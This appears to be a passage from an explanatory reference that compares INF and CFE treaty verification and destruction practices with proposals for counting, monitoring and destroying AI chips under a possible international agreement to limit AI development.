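The treaty therefore made the greatest difference for tanks that their owners would otherwise have stored and neglected. If states had stored the 18,295 tanks they reduced by November 1995, and only a tenth were still repairable, that would leave about 1,830, more than the 1,598 that Jompy found in Russia's depots in 2026. But not all of them would have been Russian. Ukraine's declared holdings fell by 2,102 tanks between 1992 and 1995, and its army could have used those tanks against the invasion.

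## Which counting practices could carry over to AI chips

Governments that wanted to limit AI chips would first have to agree on how many there were and who had them, as the INF and CFE parties did for missiles and tanks. The most detailed plan for this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of AI much smarter than humans, though they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

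Their draft would ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI model. To enforce the ban, it would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and reaching 10²⁴ operations on them would take about two years.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), suggests that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures from eight proposals into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Inspectors would monitor or dismantle any hidden chips they found.

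Destruction plays a small part in these plans. The MIRI draft would keep most chips in use. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the coalition's technical body certified that it had been destroyed under supervision and by an approved method. The draft leaves the methods to an annex that has not been written. Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain how to dismantle chips, and their tables of measures have no category for destroying them. The comparison with the INF and CFE treaties below is therefore this reference's own analysis.

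| Treaty practice | Could it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declared baseline, checked on site | With changes | Inspectors would have to check samples and sales records |
| Counting an item unless its owner proves otherwise | Yes | The rule works for items of any size |
| Closed list of named types | No | New models replace old ones too quickly |
| Thresholds supported by lists | With changes | The threshold should apply to a group's total computing power |
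| Serial numbers | With changes | Labels are easy to move |
| Shared database of inspection results | Yes | Computers can easily compare millions of numbers |
| Complete assembly | With changes | Governments would have to define a complete chip |
| Portal monitoring | With changes | Chips pass through several factories in several countries |
| Searching any space big enough for a listed item | No | A chip fits in a bag |

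### A declared baseline

The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

The stock has grown since that count. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Josh You, 2026) reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That equals 4 percent of the earlier total.

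Epoch AI's count is much less precise than the INF Treaty's Memorandum of Understanding (MOU), which listed missiles site by site. *AI Chip Owners* relies on company reports and analysts' estimates. It leaves out unsold stock and chips smuggled into China, and it shows who owns the chips but not where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million.

Under the MIRI draft, governments would have 120 days to produce a register closer to the MOU. It would give the location, type and quantity of the chips in every group above the threshold, with serial numbers where available. Governments would update it every 90 days, twice as often as the INF parties updated their data.

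Unlike their INF predecessors, inspectors could check these declarations against the chip makers' sales records. For the SS-23s, the Pentagon had only its own estimate, which was far too low. A company that had bought 50,000 chips and declared 40,000 would have to explain where the other 10,000 went. The records would be less useful for older chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia only from 2022, Google from 2023 and the other designers it includes from 2024.

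A small percentage error in the total could leave a large number of chips uncounted. The 72 undeclared SS-23s made up 2.6 percent of the missiles that the INF parties arguably should have counted. The same share of 20.2 million chips would be about 526,000.

Inspectors could not examine millions of chips individually, but a random sample can reveal whether an owner has replaced chips with dummies and moved the real ones elsewhere. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 100 are dummies. Inspectors who tested 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. With only ten dummies, the chance would fall to 26 percent, so sampling would work better against large diversions than small ones.

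The INF rule that a closed canister counts as holding a missile would suit AI chips well, because a closed server rack could likewise count as full until its owner opened it. The MIRI draft already applies this principle to broken chips.

### Named types or measured performance

A closed list like the INF Treaty's would go out of date within a year or two, because manufacturers keep introducing new chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that a new model, the B300, already accounted for most of the computing power Nvidia was selling. An agreement that named only the H100 and other chips of its time would not have covered the B300.

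A performance threshold would cover new models automatically, but designers can build products that fall just below one. Nvidia and AMD did this with the H800, H20 and MI308X so that they could sell them in China under American export controls. The CFE Treaty's calibre threshold for artillery had the same weakness.

The MIRI draft largely avoids this problem by adding up the computing power of all the chips in a group. A chip with half the speed of an H100 counts as half an H100, so its owner gains nothing by buying two of them. The draft calculates a chip's rating as follows:

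rating = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of 989 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing another chip's rating by 15,824 gives that chip's value in H100-equivalents.

The draft also sets a limit on memory, equal to the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s. If a new chip had a quarter of an H100's speed but the same 80 gigabytes of memory, an owner could have 64 of them before exceeding the speed limit, but only 16 before exceeding the memory limit. Memory that a workshop added to a board would also count towards the limit, even though the board's model name would stay the same and the change would not show up in a list of model names.

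Inspectors could check a chip's speed by running a test program on it. The owner might slow the chip down with software before the test, so inspectors should use the manufacturer's design figure if it is higher.

A list with photographs would still help governments, because inspectors could use it to recognise common models without testing them. But updating the list by consensus, as the CFE states did, would be risky if a government could delay the listing of its newest model. The threshold should therefore apply from the day a chip goes on sale, even if the chip is not yet on the list.

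Governments would also have to decide what to do about graphics cards made for video games, which can run AI models. The MIRI draft defines AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations", which resembles the CFE Treaty's wording on the purpose of vehicles. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp line separates AI chips from others. Their draft would require monitoring of any group of chips above the threshold if its owner could use it for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis.

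### What identifies a chip

CFE inspectors matched tanks to wreckage by serial number. For an AI chip, there can be separate serial numbers on the chip itself, the circuit board that holds it, the server and the rack. The rack number is the quickest to check but the weakest evidence of which chips are inside, because technicians routinely replace the boards.

Moving a printed label from one board to another might take a minute, far less time than moving a number stamped into a tank's hull. Inspectors could add their own seals, which would break if someone peeled them off.

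An electronic identity would be harder to copy. The manufacturer would store a secret key in each chip and give inspectors a matching public key. A check would then take three steps:

1. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip uses its secret key to produce a digital signature for that number.
3. The computer checks the signature with the public key. A recording of an earlier answer would fail because the number is new each time.

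Scher and Thiergart discuss using secret keys stored on chips to confirm the chips' location remotely, but warn that anyone who extracted a key could fake that chip's location. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips could withstand a determined government. Inspectors would therefore need a physical seal as well as the key.

Broken chips are a bigger difficulty because they cannot respond at all and would probably make up much of what owners offered for destruction. An owner could put a working chip's label on a broken one, hand over the broken one and keep the working one, which would be much easier to hide than a tank.

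One remedy would be to test and seal every chip when its owner first declared it. If a chip failed later, the owner would get credit for destroying it only if the seal was intact and its number matched the register. Chips that did not work at the first inspection would go on a separate list and earn no credit, so collecting scrap would not help an owner meet a reduction target.

A shared database like NATO's VERITY could flag any chip that appeared at two sites or that an owner claimed to have destroyed twice.

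### What counts as a complete chip

The CFE Treaty required a "complete assembly" but did not define the term, which led to the dispute over dismantled tanks in Poland. A similar dispute could easily arise over chips. In an H100, the manufacturer joins the processor and its memory in a single package and mounts the package on a board, which goes into a server. Factories also produce defective packages that never become working products. If an owner could present loose packages for destruction, it could collect these rejects and claim credit for them while keeping its working chips.

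Inspectors should therefore see each chip running on its board. They could then read its electronic identity, measure its memory and run a short test before technicians removed it. The owner would not have to present the whole server, because inspectors could plug the boards into a server they brought themselves. The owner could keep the power supplies, fans and cabinets, much as CFE states could keep a tank's radios.

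High-bandwidth memory, the fast type used in most leading AI chips, should count as part of the assembly because it is scarce. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes it as the bottleneck in production. Inspectors should ask the same questions about a processor presented without its memory as they would about a tank presented without its gun.

An agreement would also have to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's B300, for example, has two processors in one package, so one government might count it as one chip and another as two. This difference would not affect totals measured in H100-equivalents, but it would cause confusion in a register of serial numbers. It would be sensible to count each package as one chip, whether or not it was still attached to a board, much as the INF Treaty counted the longest stage of a dismantled missile as one missile.

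### Checks at the factories

Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty's portal monitoring as a precedent for watching chip production, but point out that a chip's abilities are hard to judge from outside. Inspectors at Votkinsk could rely on the missiles' length and had few to check. By comparison, Broadcom shipped an average of about 8,700 TPUs a day in the third quarter of 2026.

Chips have the advantage of a concentrated supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor.

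Inspectors at these plants could compare the flow of parts with the number of finished chips. Suppose the memory plants ship eight million units in a quarter and each chip needs eight. The packaging plants can then make at most one million chips. If the packaging plants report 950,000, inspectors should be able to find the other 400,000 memory units in storage or among the factory's rejects. If inspectors cannot find them, up to 50,000 chips may be missing from the count.

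Analysts outside the factories already make rougher versions of this calculation. Li and Bye used projected memory shipments to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes checking sales estimates against the supply of parts. Inspectors with access to the factories' records could be much more exact, though chips differ in how much memory they use, and some use other types of memory.

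The method would fail if a government had a complete supply chain that inspectors could not enter. China is developing its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips. Leaving some plants unmonitored, as the INF Treaty did, could leave very large numbers of chips uncounted. The MIRI draft would halt production at any plant where inspectors could not track the output.

Some of the most important chip plants are in Taiwan and South Korea, so an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough. The INF Treaty likewise needed the consent of the countries that hosted the missiles. Taiwan's political status makes an agreement harder, but Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already admits international nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

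Checks on new chips would soon cover most of the world's AI computing power. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, chips made after an agreement began would account for about 60 percent of it within a year. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which adding monitored chips would not change.

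### Hidden chips

Governments could move chips to allies before signing an agreement, as the Soviet Union did with its undeclared SS-23s. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States, about 10 percent to China, and about 18 percent to other countries.

Many chips have already left the legal supply chain. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Epoch AI has estimated the number both from reports of chips diverted abroad and from the volume that dealers resell in China, and the results largely overlap. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the owners of roughly a million chips worldwide cannot be identified.

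A hidden stock of chips could matter even if it was a tiny share of the total. The table shows the MIRI draft's figures for how long different groups of chips would need to reach the level of training the draft bans. It combines these with Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what someone could see from outside.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the banned amount of training | Visible signs |
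|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Very large building and power supply |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Cooling towers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 117 days | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A thousand H100s would be about 0.005% of the chips Epoch AI has counted, yet someone could use them to break the proposed ban in less than two weeks. The undeclared SS-23s were a far larger share of the INF missiles but made little military difference.

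Satellites would be little help in finding a group this small. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In a test, it found every one that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four that used less. If the owner were hiding the chips, even a group of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice.

The INF Treaty let inspectors search any space big enough to hold a listed item. Applied to chips, this rule would cover every cupboard and suitcase. Hosts would not accept such a search, and inspectors could not finish it. Challenge inspections like those under the CFE Treaty would be more practical, but inspectors would need to know where to look. Sales records, electricity bills and informants could provide leads, although small sites would be harder to find this way because they buy less, use less power and employ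 fewer people who might talk.

Hidden chips would become somewhat less dangerous as they age, since AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. But better training methods could offset this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a thousand hidden chips could do two years from now what would take nine thousand today. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient training as well as chips.

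## Which destruction and observation practices could carry over to AI chips

Under the INF Treaty, neither side could destroy a missile unless the other side's inspectors were present, while under the CFE Treaty a state could cut up a tank without inspectors present. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues follows the stricter INF rule but leaves the methods of destruction open.

The INF treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* set out procedures meant to let inspectors reliably establish the type and number of items and to prevent anyone from restoring them. Restoration is the smaller worry with chips, because an industrial shredder can ruin one beyond repair in seconds. Inspectors would have more trouble establishing what went into the shredder, since a working chip, a broken one and a dummy can look the same.

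### Where to cut a chip

A processor's circuits are on its die, a thin rectangle of silicon. In an H100, the die covers about eight square centimetres and shares a package with five working stacks of memory. Solder holds the package to its circuit board.

That solder is equivalent to an assembly joint. If a worker sawed through the board beside the package, a repair workshop could heat the solder, lift the package off and mount it on a new board. The owner would lose only the board, which is worth far less than the die and memory.

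An agreement could require owners to break every die and memory stack in the package, which would be the equivalent of cutting a launcher's arm through solid metal. Removing a memory stack intact is much harder than moving a whole package, but high-bandwidth memory is scarce enough that someone might try. Scher and colleagues would also ban the salvage or resale of components without permission. The CFE Treaty was less strict, since it let states keep every part that its protocol did not list.

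One crack or drilled hole would probably stop a die from working, but inspectors and owners could argue about whether it had, as they could about cracks in a tank's hull. Manufacturers sell processors with defective sections switched off, so damage to one corner would not prove that the rest was useless.

A limit on the size of the pieces would be easier to check. Suppose all the debris had to fall through a mesh with 5-millimetre openings. An H100 die is about 26 millimetres across and a memory stack about 10, so neither could get through whole. Inspectors could check the mesh with a ruler. The CFE states set a similar limit for Germany's "cheese slicer", although they allowed pieces up to a metre long.

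### Shredding, burning and melting

Two American agencies publish rules for destroying electronic equipment that has held sensitive data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as a draft in July 2025, defines each method by what it leaves behind. The *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), from the National Security Agency (NSA), also specifies temperatures and refers users to lists of approved machines. The table applies their methods to chips.

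| Method | What should be left | Difficulty with chips |
|---|---|---|
| Bending or cutting | A damaged device | The cut may miss the die |
| Shredding | Small particles | Coarse pieces could contain a whole die |
| Pulverising | Fine powder or dust | Nobody can identify or count the chips afterwards |
| Incineration | Ash | Silicon does not burn to ash in an ordinary fire |
| Melting | A liquid, which then hardens | The furnace has to be much hotter than for most metals in a circuit board |

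The NSA accepts incineration above 500°C for memory chips and similar devices. That temperature melts solder and burns the plastic in a board, but silicon melts at about 1,414°C, so a die could come out in one piece. Its circuits would probably have failed, but inspectors could not confirm that by looking. They would also need to see the die crushed, much as INF crews crushed the motor cases that survived a burn.

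Both agencies want to prevent data recovery, while an AI agreement would need to prevent reuse of the chip. Their rules for memory are too lenient for that purpose. According to the NSA, ordinary working memory (DRAM) is clean within 60 minutes of losing power. High-bandwidth memory is a type of DRAM, so an owner could meet this standard by unplugging it for an hour, and the memory would still work.

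In other ways, the data rules are stricter than necessary for AI chips. NIST advises against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because a laboratory might recover some data from the fragments. This concern would not apply to processors, since a fragment of one cannot train an AI model.

The NSA also tells its staff to remove labels before destroying a device, to work in bulk where feasible and to mix the debris. This protects secrets, but inspectors who arrived afterwards would have no serial numbers to match. They would have to record the chips beforehand and watch them all the way to the shredder, as INF inspectors watched a rocket stage. A workable procedure might be:

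1. Inspectors look inside the empty shredder and its collection bin.
2. They read each chip's electronic identity and test it.
3. A technician removes the board from the test server and puts it on a conveyor belt, in full view.
4. The shredder breaks up the board, and anything that does not fall through the mesh goes back in.
5. Inspectors compare the weight of the debris with the weight of the boards.
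6. Both sides sign a certificate listing the serial numbers.

The weighing is meant to catch an owner who diverts boards inside the shredder. Some dust would escape, so a small difference in weight would not show whether boards had been diverted, and inspectors would still need to search the shredder at the end.

### Proving that a chip is real

Under the CFE Treaty, destroying a T-55 with a seized engine counted the same toward required reductions as destroying one in working order, and anyone could see that it was a tank. An AI agreement would have to require that chips work before they are destroyed, because owners could otherwise hand over broken chips and keep working ones.

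A functional test would check the chip's identity, memory and speed. The inspectors' server would first confirm the chip's identity using its secret key. It would then fill the memory with random numbers and read them back to check whether any memory was missing, and time the chip as it multiplied two large grids of random numbers.

Multiplying two grids of numbers, each with 16,384 rows and columns, takes about 8.8 trillion operations (2 × 16,384³). At its rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second, an H100 would finish in about 9 milliseconds. Its predecessor, the A100, is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and would need about 28 milliseconds. Real chips rarely reach their rated speed, so inspectors should compare the measured time with that of a genuine chip of the same model. INF inspectors used reference readings in a similar way to tell an SS-25 missile from an SS-20.

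A dummy could pass this test only by calculating as fast as the real chip. It would then be as useful as the real chip, so destroying it would be just as good. The owner's best way to cheat would be to hide a radio or cable that passed the questions to a real chip elsewhere. To prevent this, inspectors should run the test on their own server, in a shielded room with no outside connection.

Inspectors cannot run the test on broken chips. They could instead rely on the seals and register described in the previous section, and X-ray a few packages to confirm that each contained a die and the right number of memory stacks. An X-ray would reveal an empty package, but not whether the chip had ever worked.

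### What the test might give away

INF negotiators banned instruments on burning rocket stages so that the owner could not learn anything useful from the destruction. A chip's owner might instead try to get useful work out of the test. An H100 performs only about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in a minute, but if all 20.2 million AI chips were H100s and each ran for a minute, together they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴, slightly more than the MIRI draft would allow for training a model. Inspectors should therefore choose the numbers used in the test and keep the chips disconnected from one another.

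The test might also show inspectors details such as how fast a chip runs, how much power it draws and how often it makes errors. This would matter little for an H100, which anyone can buy or rent, but more for a chip that a company had designed for its own data centres. The server could limit the disclosure by reporting only whether each chip had passed.

The owner might also worry that the inspectors' software would copy data left on the board. An hour without power would clear the main memory, but some boards have other memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. The owner would need to erase or remove that memory beforehand, much as missile crews took out the guidance parts.

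### Twenty million chips

CFE states reduced an average of 39 weapons a day. At that rate, destroying 20.2 million chips would take about 1,400 years:

20,200,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 518,000 days

Owners would have to destroy about 16,600 chips a day to finish in 40 months, the time the CFE Treaty allowed. INF inspectors spent about seven person-days on each missile, which would be impossible for chips.

The job looks more manageable when counted in racks. Nvidia sells a rack that holds 72 chips. If all 20.2 million chips were in such racks, there would be about 280,000 racks, nearly five times the 58,000 weapons that CFE states had announced as reduced by May 1996. At 39 racks a day, destroying them would take almost 20 years. To finish in 40 months, owners would have to destroy about 230 a day.

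The MIRI draft would keep most AI chips in use, and nobody is proposing to destroy all of them. Destroying a tenth of all AI chips would involve about 28,000 racks, half the number of weapons in the CFE total.

Racks would be a sensible unit for giving notice and for transport, but not for awarding credit, because an owner could replace eight of the chips in a 72-chip rack with dummies without changing the rack's appearance. Inspectors could test all 72 at once without taking the rack apart, but they would then have to trust the owner's servers and cabling.

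Testing would not take long. If each test took five minutes, including the time to plug in the board, a thousand test positions working around the clock could test 288,000 chips a day and all 20.2 million in ten weeks. Removing the boards would take more labour, about 500 people working for a year at three minutes per chip. That is a large operation, but an ordinary one for an industry that installed the same chips by hand.

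### What a random sample can prove

Inspectors could save time by testing a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips an owner presents are fake. The chance that a sample of *n* chips contains no fakes is about:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 percent are fake, this falls below 5 percent once *n* reaches 299, whether the owner has presented 100,000 chips or 20 million.

The table shows how many tests they would need if the fakes were mixed in with all 20.2 million chips.

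| Number of fakes | Share of all chips | Tests needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 202,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 20,200 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | About 60,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | About 600,000 |
| 16 | 0.00008% | About 3.4 million |

Testing a sample can show that the share of fakes is small, but a small share of a large stock can still be many chips. If inspectors tested 300 chips and all were genuine, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of the total were fake. Under the CFE Treaty, 1 percent of the 58,000 weapons would have been 580, spread across many countries and several types. One percent of 20.2 million chips is 202,000, and an owner who had kept that many real H100s would need only about an hour and a half to do the amount of training the MIRI draft bans. The draft would let someone own 16 H100s without monitoring, and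 to have a good chance of finding at least one fake if there were only 16, inspectors would have to test about 17 percent of all the chips.

Sixteen H100s would be too slow to matter much, so a detection target of 1,000 fakes makes more sense, and 60,000 tests would be feasible. But each chip would have to be switched on anyway to confirm its identity, and testing its memory and speed would add only a minute or two. It would be better to test every working chip electronically and use sampling for slower checks, such as X-rays.

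For sampling to work, the owner must hand over the whole batch before inspectors choose which chips to test. Otherwise the owner could put the real chips where inspectors were likely to look. The penalty for a fake should also be larger than the gain from passing it off as real. For example, the owner could lose credit for the entire batch until inspectors had tested every chip in it.

Inspectors could test every chip the owner brought them and still learn nothing about the chips the owner didn't bring, as happened with the undeclared SS-23 missiles.

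### Conversion to restricted use

The CFE Treaty let a state turn a tank into a bulldozer. Owners of AI chips could similarly limit them to running finished models (inference) rather than training new ones. The chips would keep most of their commercial value, so demand for converted chips would be far higher than it was for converted tanks.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions only needs to receive and send text, so the groups could still answer users but could not train a large model together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access for inspectors. Five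 of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits of this kind.

A bandwidth limit that depends on the cables rather than the chip is weak because an owner could reverse it by plugging in a faster cable. By contrast, a crew had to ruin a tank's gun and cut away part of its hull before the converted tank stopped counting toward the treaty limit. Better methods of training across slow connections would also weaken the bandwidth limit, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in this area among the main difficulties for verification.

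Permanent conversion would require different hardware. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can only run finished models, but expect this to take years. Another idea is to add a secure processor to existing chips, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

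Until such hardware exists, an agreement should treat a restricted chip as monitored, not destroyed. Under the CFE Treaty, a tank was no longer counted after the first stage of conversion, and the right to inspect finished conversions later expired. Both rules would be unsafe for a chip that its owner could restore within hours.

Owners could also switch surplus chips off and leave them in place under observation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable because inspectors can have the power cut to a whole building from one point. A shutdown would be useful for chips awaiting destruction. Keeping chips this way permanently would resemble Russia's depots in Siberia, except that the chips would need no repairs before being used again.

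### Transfers, museums and accidents

Cascading would work better with chips than it did with tanks, because a ceiling could count computing power instead of items. An ally at its limit that accepted 1,000 H100s would then have to destroy about 3,200 A100s, so the group's total computing power would not rise, however modern the new chips were.

Location matters less for chips than for tanks, though. A company in one country can use chips in another over the internet, so a transfer may not change who benefits from them. The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice of any transfer, prior approval and a chance for inspectors to watch. Sales between members would normally be approved. A sale to a country outside the agreement would be more like Germany's sales of tanks to Finland, which removed the tanks from the count but left them working.

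Most of the CFE Treaty's smaller exemptions should be dropped for chips, because they were set as percentages and would exempt too many chips. The protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists let a state write off 1.5 percent of its permitted holdings as accidental losses and put 1 percent on display. Under those rules, a country allowed 10 million chips could write off 150,000 and display 100,000.

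Exempting a fixed number of working chips for museums would be harmless. The CFE Treaty let each state keep two working examples of every equipment type to exhibit, and two chips of each model could do little AI training. The NSA already has its staff ask the National Cryptologic Museum whether a device has historical value before they destroy it. Museums could display any further chips with a broken die under an intact cover, since visitors would not see the difference.

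Chips fail much more often than tanks burn or aircraft crash, so an allowance for accidents would be easy to abuse. The MIRI draft's rule that broken chips stay on the count could also cover fires and thefts. Inspectors could visit the site promptly, as they could under the INF Treaty, and any chip without identifiable remains would stay on the count. This would be hard on an honest owner whose chips sank with a ship, but such cases should be rare.

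### Secrecy and private owners

Military secrecy limited what inspectors could see under both treaties, but the hosts usually controlled the weapons and the base. A data centre may hold one company's chips, another's AI models and the private data of millions of customers. The owner could reduce the risk of exposing this information by sending surplus chips to a separate destruction site, as the INF parties did with missiles. Inspectors would then not need to enter the data centre during the destruction, but they would have to seal the chips before the journey and check the seals on arrival.

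The treaties occasionally involved private companies. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah owned by the Hercules company, and contractors cut up American tanks in Italy. But the weapons belonged to governments or their allies, or the company was making them under government contract. With chips, a government would have to order companies to destroy their own property.

Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States enforced on its companies through a 1998 law. They suggest that the US government could gather chips into monitored sites by using its power to take private property for public purposes, if it paid fair compensation. Their draft otherwise leaves chips in private hands. Destruction would probably raise the same legal question, and the bill would be much larger. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, replacing a million H100s would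 cost about $31 billion. By comparison, the US spent about $5.5 million scrapping its tanks and howitzers under the CFE Treaty.

Owners would offer older chips first because they would be cheaper, so the compensation rules would have to match the counting rules. If a government paid the original price for every chip, owners would have a reason to buy broken ones and present them as their own. Paying the current market price, and only for chips that passed the test, would remove most of the profit.

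### Easier to crush, harder to account for

Chips would be easier to destroy than missiles or tanks in several ways. They contain no propellant or explosives, so inspectors would not have to retreat six kilometres, and nobody would need a test range or good weather. Workers would still need protection from dust and fumes. There is also little material to destroy. The dies of 20.2 million H100s, laid side by side, would cover about 1.6 hectares, or a little more than two football pitches.

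A few companies design most AI chips, and they could supply inspectors with reference chips, test programs and lists of serial numbers. CFE inspectors, by contrast, had to recognise about 100 types of artillery piece from photographs. Inspectors can also confirm a chip's identity and test how well it works within minutes, which was not possible with tanks.

The difficulties come from the same small size. A technician can carry an H100 out of a building by hand, whereas moving an SS-20 took a special vehicle. The shredding would take place indoors, out of satellites' view, so other governments would depend entirely on the inspectors' presence and records. The inspectors would also have less room for error, because a thousand missing chips among millions could matter more than a few dozen missing tanks.

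Manufacturers could also replace destroyed chips much faster than arms factories could replace missiles. If the world's total AI computing power grew as fast as quarterly sales have, new chips would make up for a 10 percent cut in about six weeks. The INF Treaty banned producing the missiles it covered as well as keeping existing ones, and a cut in AI chips would need a similar limit on new ones to last.
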